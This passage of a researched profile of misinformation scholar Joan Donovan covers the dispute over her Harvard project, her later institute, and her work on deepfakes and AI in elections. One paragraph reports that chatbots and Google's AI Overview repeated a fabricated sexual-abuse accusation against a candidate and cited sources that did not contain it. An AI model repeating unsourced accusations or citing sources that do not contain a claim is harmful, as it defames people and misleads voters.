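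Donovan told the Associated Press reporter Bajak (2023) that she knew of no search for a new leader (*Disinformation scholar accuses Harvard of muzzling her work related to Facebook*). In its statement, the school did not name anyone it had approached. She also says that in October 2022 she and Jonathan Zittrain, a director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, planned to satisfy the rule by moving the team to the center under a tenured anthropology professor.

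The plan fell through after the Crimson's report in February. Donovan says the centre's executive director told her on a call that she herself, the director, lacked the "political capital" to bring in someone Elmendorf had "targeted". If Donovan remembers the call correctly, the dean's opposition had become a bigger obstacle than the rule, but that would not show that Meta was behind his opposition.

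The school's statement that it did not fire Donovan is accurate only in a narrow sense. According to Whistleblower Aid, her contract ran to the end of 2024, but on 13 July 2023 the school told her that her job would end on 31 August. It offered to let her stay as an adjunct lecturer. She turned down severance pay, which she regarded as a payoff for her silence. The project closed a year and a week after her August 2022 meeting with Elmendorf, so it did get "more than a year", but it ended about ten months earlier than planned.

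Her staff status also affected who controlled her money and her writing. Donovan says about $3.1 million remained from a $5 million gift for TaSC and that Elmendorf refused to consider giving it back. Under the gift agreement, the school made the spending decisions, but the dean was to consult the donor before redirecting the fund. Her lawyers allege, "on information and belief", that the school did not consult the donor. Donovan also says Elmendorf told her that the school would assert ownership of *Meme Wars*.

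Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked the university's general counsel, Diane Lopez, whether TaSC's research would stay public. Lopez replied that it would, but that Harvard owns what its staff write. Lessig answered that a university compromises its integrity if some of the people who teach there lack academic independence. His objection has force whatever the reason for the closure, because the school relied on a distinction between faculty and staff that gave a researcher with a national reputation little protection.

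### The gift and the dean's email

The $500 million gift made headlines, but its timing is weak evidence that it led Harvard to end the project. The money went to the university for a separate purpose, and none of it went to the Kennedy School. Elmendorf told the Chronicle that the gift "played no role whatsoever". The pledge came less than six weeks after the Dean's Council meeting, but such gifts take a long time to arrange, and Donovan herself says that this one must have been months in the works. If so, her remarks on 29 October cannot have prompted it.

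Harvard might still have wanted to avoid offending a donor. The dates are consistent with both that motive and the school's explanation, but more than eight months passed between the pledge and the meeting at which Elmendorf told Donovan of the closure. In the disclosure, Donovan's lawyers quote no message connecting the gift with her project.

Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer at the time of the Dean's Council meeting, had closer ties to the school. She gave it more than $5 million between 2012 and 2018, Semafor reported. Elmendorf had been her undergraduate adviser, and he attended her wedding on 20 August 2022, four days before he told Donovan that he was closing TaSC. Their friendship is a fair reason to ask whether he should have decided the future of a project that criticised her company. The timing of the wedding adds little, since a dean presumably takes more than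 four days to decide to close a project of this size. Nothing public shows that he and Sandberg discussed Donovan.

Elmendorf's email of 8 November 2021 is better evidence that criticism from people close to Facebook had reached him. He opened by mentioning the Dean's Council discussion, then asked Donovan three things:

- how she measured misinformation, and how the present compared with earlier eras
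- how anyone could define it without an "independent arbiter of truth"
- how her research supported her comments on current events

He added that someone had pointed out to him that the school's journal, the Misinformation Review, had published little about Facebook. Donovan recognised Facebook's arguments in these questions. Zuckerberg had said publicly that the company should not be an "arbiter of truth", a phrase that had become a running joke among misinformation researchers. She concluded that Facebook was communicating with the dean, directly or through others.

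But an economist such as Elmendorf could have come up with the questions himself, and scholars with no stake in Facebook have raised similar ones. He may also have been repeating what he had heard from the council, whose members are there partly to give advice. The email makes it quite likely that Schrage's objections influenced what the dean asked, but it isn't enough to show that they influenced the closure more than nine months later.

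Donovan told CJR that it made no difference whether Meta had pressured Elmendorf or he had simply realised that wealthy donors would dislike her work, because her project closed either way. That is true for her, but the two accusations differ greatly in how easily they can be tested. If Meta applied pressure, there should be a conversation or message that an investigator could find. If Elmendorf acted on a guess about what donors wanted, there might be no trace of it, and he couldn't prove that he hadn't acted on one.

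### Who ran the archive

Donovan and Sweeney each say they led the work on the Facebook Files archive. The emails in Donovan's disclosure suggest that she had the idea and Sweeney's lab did most of the building. Donovan emailed Sweeney on 16 October 2021 to propose a searchable archive and ask whether she might host it. In June 2023 Sweeney wrote to her that "the concept starts with Frances and you", but that the lab had been by far the largest contributor and had put in nearly $1 million of people and resources. According to the archive's history page, the documents were delivered anonymously to Sweeney's lab. Donovan says this is false, because she obtained them.

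On 1 June 2023 Donovan wrote to Sweeney that she had just noticed TaSC's name was missing from the archive's front page, and that she could no longer sign in. She said it felt like retaliation. Sweeney replied that the front page listed only the organisations currently contributing, as with her other projects, and that the history page would credit Donovan's part. Her explanation is plausible, though TaSC had stopped contributing partly because the school was closing it down.

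The emails also show that Donovan's colleagues were worried about Facebook. On the day the dean's questions arrived, Sweeney suggested taking TaSC off the website so that the company could not claim bias before the archive opened. In April 2022, Sweeney drafted a note to Elmendorf suggesting he might tell Schrage and Sandberg that Facebook stood to benefit most from the archive. Donovan does not know whether Sweeney sent it. According to the disclosure, someone at a planning meeting that August raised the concern that Schrage would upset the dean.

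These messages are the strongest part of Donovan's case. They show people at Harvard adjusting a research project to what they thought a company and a dean would accept, which can restrict research even if nobody makes a threat. They do not show that Meta got what it wanted, and the archive did open, to researchers with early access in May 2023 and to a wider public in October.

Sweeney said that her team let Meta review the archive for privacy and security problems a few weeks before the public launch, then decided for itself which suggestions to accept. A school spokesman told Bajak that Meta asked for more than 800 redactions across roughly 20,000 images and that the team made about 160, nearly all to remove the names of junior employees or outsiders. By that count, the team rejected about four in five requests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Meta controlled the archive.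 However, the figures come from the school, and they don't cover the workshops and press campaign about the documents' contents that Donovan had wanted to add. She told Bajak that the finished archive was less ambitious and less open than she had envisioned. Sweeney's team chose to keep commentary separate from the archive, partly so that Facebook could not accuse it of having an agenda.

### The recording and the former staff

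Outsiders can check Donovan's description of the Dean's Council meeting better than any other part of her account. In her declaration, she said that Schrage "monopolized the discussion", accused her of misreading the documents and kept speaking angrily while she tried to answer. She said another member had to raise her voice to calm him.

The Kennedy School gave Lee a video of the meeting, and her description of it in the Chronicle is very different from Donovan's account. The moderator calls on Schrage, who says that he disagrees with much of what he has heard but that this is "not the topic here". He does not mention the leaked files. He asks how Donovan defines misinformation, whether television networks should be punished for reporting it, and whether Facebook should have to remove a news outlet that the Philippine government accuses of spreading falsehoods. He speaks for three minutes,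 and Donovan answers for five and a half without interruption. Other members then ask questions, and Schrage does not speak again. Donovan's lawyer suggested that someone might have edited the video, but no evidence of editing has emerged.

Two attendees had told Semafor that Schrage aggressively challenged the premise of Donovan's work, so she did not invent the disagreement. A hostile question can feel much worse to the person answering it than it looks on video. But her claims that he dominated the discussion and talked over her are about what he did, and they do not match Lee's account of the recording. The mismatch matters for the rest of her case because she and Elmendorf were alone at the August 2022 meeting, and much of what the public knows about it depends on her memory.

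Eleven former members of TaSC told Lee that they had seen no evidence of Meta pressuring Harvard to end the project. Junior staff would not normally hear what a dean says to donors, so their accounts cannot rule out a private conversation. Still, some of them should have noticed if interference from Meta had shaped the project's daily work, as Donovan alleges. Laura Manley, the Shorenstein Center's executive director, disputed Donovan's account of a conversation between Manley and one of Donovan's employees. Donovan had not been present for that conversation. She told Lee that she stood by her declaration. "I didn't make up anything," she said. "If I had, it would be easy to disprove."

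Donovan asked Harvard, the Massachusetts attorney general and the US Department of Education to investigate. An official investigation could have questioned Elmendorf, Schrage and Sandberg and obtained their correspondence. In December 2023 the attorney general's office said it was reviewing her complaint, and the department would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, according to Times Higher Education's *Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder* (2023). Harvard did not directly say whether it would investigate. Neither government office appears to have announced findings since.

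## Boston University and her work on faked media and generative AI

Donovan started as an assistant professor in Boston University's College of Communication on 1 September 2023, the day after her job at Harvard ended. The tenure-track post, a joint appointment in the journalism department and the Division of Emerging Media Studies, gave her the faculty status she had lacked at Harvard. In Boston University's *Joan Donovan, Nationally Recognized Expert in Misinformation and Disinformation, Joins BU Faculty* (2023), she said she had wanted a place "that would offer me the most academic freedom".

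Her teaching, which was to begin in the spring of 2024, focuses on media manipulation, the effects of disinformation campaigns, and how movements, parties, governments and companies try to shape news coverage. She also hoped to help journalists develop new digital methods for investigations. In a 2024 interview with student journalists for Gibbons and Buckser's *A peek inside the world of Joan Donovan*, she said Boston University spread power among its faculty "a little bit more flatly" than Harvard did. She was still considering a lawsuit against Harvard. Boston University listed her in the same post in July 2026, as did her own institute's website in November.

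### An institute and an unfinished observatory

That institute is the Critical Internet Studies Institute, a Boston nonprofit that Donovan founded and now runs with Chris Gilliard, a scholar of privacy and surveillance. According to its *Mission and Vision*, all its money comes from charitable giving. Its fiscal sponsor is Aspiration Tech, a registered charity, which lets the institute take donations without setting up a charity of its own. The directors decide what the institute studies and says, control that Donovan did not have at Harvard, though donors can still decline to give.

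At the Critical Internet Studies Institute, Donovan studies networked incitement, which the institute now defines as using social media to organise political violence through disinformation and harassment. This definition is broader than the one her Harvard team applied to the Capitol attack. The anthropologist Stephen Rea leads the project and monitors "voter vigilante" groups. Gilliard's Luxury Surveillance Lab studies tracking devices that people buy willingly. In September 2026 the institute published *Refusing Data Centers*, a briefing on the groups, influencers and conspiracy theories in the American movement against data centres. The institute also trains journalists and civil rights advocates. At a 2026 workshop at the University of Chicago, senior staff from the news organisation ProPublica taught participants how to investigate the messaging app Telegram.

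The institute has also taken over the most ambitious plan Donovan brought to Boston, an "internet observatory" of everything that nationally elected politicians post online. She meant to build it with a collaborator at McGill University, starting with the United States, Canada, India and New Zealand. She hoped that within a couple of years a new law would have the National Archives take it over. The Critical Internet Studies Institute's *The People's Observatory* lists additional partners, including researchers at universities in Washington state, Texas, New Zealand and Italy, and colleagues at UNESCO. The institute plans to publish daily, weekly, monthly and yearly reports that anyone can understand, and to offer larger datasets to researchers.

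The observatory would help with a weakness in her Harvard work, where her team often could not see how far a post had travelled. It would also avoid some of the privacy problems of collecting ordinary people's posts. But it does not appear to have opened, as the institute still described one of its analysts, Rick Valenzuela, as working on creating it in November 2026. Access to data is a likely obstacle, since Donovan has often complained that technology companies have closed the channels researchers used to collect posts.

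### Deepfakes and cheap fakes

Donovan's main contribution to the debate about AI-made media dates from her Harvard years. In September 2019, she and the information scientist Britt Paris published *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a report for Data & Society, in response to news coverage predicting an "information apocalypse". They argued that people had been making deceptive recordings for decades and had rarely needed advanced technology to do it (Paris and Donovan, 2019).

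They placed the techniques on a spectrum, with deepfakes at one end. Deepfakes use machine learning to alter or generate faces, bodies and voices. In 2019 they took a lot of computing power and training data, so few people could make them. One of the report's examples, according to the technology news site TechRound, was a public service announcement in which the comedian Jordan Peele made Barack Obama appear to say things he had not said. Another was a fake video of Mark Zuckerberg that the artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe made with an Israeli start-up.

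Towards the other end the techniques get simpler, and more people can use them. Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fake" for these. Examples include editing a picture in Photoshop, speeding footage up or slowing it down, and filming a lookalike. Relabelling a video of one event as another needs no special software. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* gives the example of a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, that someone slowed down in August 2020 so that she seemed drunk. Another video with the same claim had gone viral a year earlier. The entry also cites an NPR report that deepfakes were mostly absent from the 2020 presidential election because cheap fakes worked well enough.

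The report's larger argument is that before a court or a newspaper relies on a recording, somebody has to establish where it came from and what it shows. "Media requires social work for it to be considered as evidence," Paris and Donovan write. They argue that powerful people have historically used decisions about what counts as evidence to protect their own position. When a new technology unsettles the old rules, trusted institutions write new ones. If those institutions leave the job to a few technical experts, the experts gain power, and people who already had little say, including women, people of colour and gay and transgender people, become easier to harm. Paris and Donovan therefore want social remedies alongside technical ones, with expertise shared among the communities most at risk.

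Detection software cannot be enough, because real footage can be mislabelled. Even a perfect detector of altered video would pass real footage of a riot in one city that was labelled as another, so a reporter would still need to find someone who could recognise the street.

Paris and Donovan want to give expertise to people whom fakes are likely to hurt, a remedy that is harder to defend than their diagnosis. Donovan's own research describes how amateurs on 4chan interpreted screenshots they had collected after the Charlottesville attack and accused the wrong man. The people Paris and Donovan have in mind are very different from an anonymous message board, but any community that judges evidence needs a way to find out when it is wrong, and technical experts can often provide one.

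### From the Biden robocall to the Springfield cats

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received an automated phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice urged Democrats to save their vote for November, falsely implying that anyone who voted in the primary could not vote in the general election. A dispute within his party had kept Biden off the ballot, but supporters were running a write-in campaign for him.

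A political operative later admitted commissioning the call, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). The fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than twenty minutes to make. Its technique made it a deepfake, but it was cheaper and quicker to make than many cheap fakes. Donovan described websites where a customer could choose a politician from a menu and type a script. The 2019 spectrum was based on the assumption that the most sophisticated fakes would also be the hardest to make, which was no longer true, at least for voices.

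She wrote about the call in *Fake Biden robocall to New Hampshire voters highlights how easy it is*, published in The Conversation on the day of the primary. She argued that whether people believe a deepfake depends on where they come across it and who shares it. Without a confirmed source, it would never be accepted in court, but it could still keep people from voting. She added that tracing the source had become harder because technology companies had restricted access to their data and laid off safety staff.

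A phone call gives the listener very little context to judge by. Donovan noted that cloned voices usually sounded choppy but became very believable in a robocall. She also wrote that such calls make it "virtually impossible to tell facts from fakes", which overstates the problem. Two days after this call, she could already tell her readers that it was probably a deepfake, but some voters had heard only the call.

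The authorities acted quickly by legal standards. On 6 February New Hampshire's attorney general named the two Texas companies behind the calls, and two days later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1991 ban on artificial voices in robocalls covers AI-generated voices. Donovan updated her article for The Conversation as *FCC bans robocalls using deepfake voice clones*, and still expected more such campaigns. The companies were named two weeks after the primary, so such penalties can discourage future callers but come too late for voters who have already received the calls.

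In March 2024 she discussed generative AI more broadly in an interview for Marketplace's *Spotting tech-driven disinformation isn't getting easier* (2024). She said that truth "has always been a human process", and that language models trained on Reddit and Wikipedia have no standard for it and so "no relationship to the truth". She did not think AI could identify disinformation reliably, but expected it to produce large amounts of disinformation from any theory a person wanted to push. She was also starting to study whether a small number of people make most deepfakes. If so, prosecuting a few of them could achieve a good deal.

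She doubted that chatbots would find enough customers, and compared them to early social media companies "building tools in search of a consumer". That prediction has turned out badly, since chatbots from Google and Microsoft were in wide use by 2026. The phrase "no relationship to the truth" is also too strong. A chatbot that searches the web can often give a correct answer when reliable sources have published one, though it may do much worse when they have not.

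In the same interview, she described the idea that AI will learn to run itself and destroy humanity as hype. She said such fears make the technology seem incredibly powerful, when it is "iterative" and grew out of years of people being online. This passing remark works better as a complaint about marketing than as an answer to people who worry about losing control of AI, because a technology that improves step by step can still become very powerful. Her institute has since staged *Everyone Hates AI*, an experimental lecture in which the audience plays rogue AI agents, according to the Critical Internet Studies Institute's *Programs*. The lecture is a teaching exercise and doesn't indicate how likely Donovan thinks such agents are.

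Most of her later examples are AI images that did not need to fool anyone. She told the Boston University students about pictures of children holding cats in the rubble of Gaza, with no blood in sight, which struck her as propaganda designed to produce a feeling. When PEN America, a writers' group that defends free expression, asked her about disinformation in the 2024 election, she did not mention AI. She said the year's biggest campaign was the false claim that migrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, which Donald Trump repeated in a televised debate. Researchers in 2016 had worried about anonymous accounts and fake news sites, but now a presidential candidate was spreading the falsehood himself.

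She discussed Springfield again in a 2025 lecture at Chautauqua, a summer lecture series in New York State. Brown reports in *Joan Donovan — scholar of media, memes — untangles internet's political influence* that AI-generated pictures followed the debate, showing Trump rescuing kittens or sitting on a private plane surrounded by animals. Hardly anyone could have mistaken these for photographs, but Donovan argued that they drew people into the story, including people who would have ignored a political message. Springfield then received bomb threats, and state troopers patrolled its schools. Her account fits the 2019 report well, since the lie was powerful because Trump told it. It is less clear what the pictures added, because his words had already reached a national television audience.

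### What she recommends

Since 2024 Donovan has summed up her remedy as TALK, for "timely, accurate, local knowledge". Her main proposals are these:

- Social media companies should design their systems to favour such knowledge over disruption and divisiveness.
- A board should oversee the companies' handling of election falsehoods and set penalties for people who push disinformation into the mainstream.
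- Federal and state authorities should investigate anyone who uses technology to keep people from voting.
- The public should doubt claims that do not come from a verified source, such as local television news.
- Ordinary users should behave a little like reporters, or "journal-ish", and take care over what they pass on.

She also advised journalists covering the second Trump administration to plan for their own safety, check their liability insurance, and move conversations with sources from X to the encrypted app Signal.

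A board would struggle to penalise people for disinformation, because many who spread a false story believe it, and it is hard to prove that a particular person did not. A ban on impersonation is easier to enforce, because investigators only have to show that Biden never recorded the message. Under TALK, somebody would still have to pay the local reporters whose work a platform promotes.

### The evidence from the 2024 and 2026 elections

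*Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 review for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, concluded that the effect of generative AI on the 2024 elections had been exaggerated. Many people had expected AI fakes to disrupt those elections. But it is hard to persuade large numbers of people, and hard to reach the ones a campaign wants to persuade. Messages that AI tailors to individual voters have had limited success, and people's circumstances, culture and personal lives influence their votes more than AI content does.

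This agrees with the report's claim that deepfakes were not a new kind of threat to democracy, but for different reasons. Paris and Donovan were writing about who gets to interpret evidence, which a review of what sways voters cannot settle. The review is stronger evidence against Donovan's March 2024 warning that impersonating a candidate "can be disastrous, even if it's just a prank". In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) agree that AI did not cause the widespread catastrophe some had feared in 2024, but warn against mistaking this for stability.

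By the 2026 midterms, AI chatbots could also spread the claims made in faked videos. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard found Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeating the accusation the next morning. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated it and cited pages that did not mention it.

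Brandt attributes this to a data void, which occurs when people search for something that no reliable source has covered yet. Donovan had told Marketplace something similar in 2024, saying that disinformation tends to spread where timely, accurate local knowledge is missing. But even a good local newspaper may not have reported on a fabrication in the first hours after it appears. Brandt wants AI companies to make their chatbots warn users when information is scarce or thinly sourced, which would help during those hours.

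The Talarico case supports the 2019 argument that detecting fakes is not enough. Once a chatbot had turned the accusation into text, a user had no video to examine. The case also complicates Donovan's advice to judge a claim by who is passing it on, since many people would trust Google more than an unknown account on X. Paris and Donovan worried that a few experts would gain the power to decide what counts as true. In this case, software gave the claim credibility even though no expert had looked at it. This is only one case, and NewsGuard's test does not show how many people read the answers or whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

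Researchers have made more progress in measuring attention than persuasion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, report on a study by Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub that followed Storm-1516's invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. Its premise is that Russia now mostly tries to influence what people talk about. Donovan similarly views media manipulation as a contest for attention, and search data offer a way to test this view, which her case studies lacked. The data can show that a story made people curious, though someone who searches for a rumour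 may be checking whether it is false.
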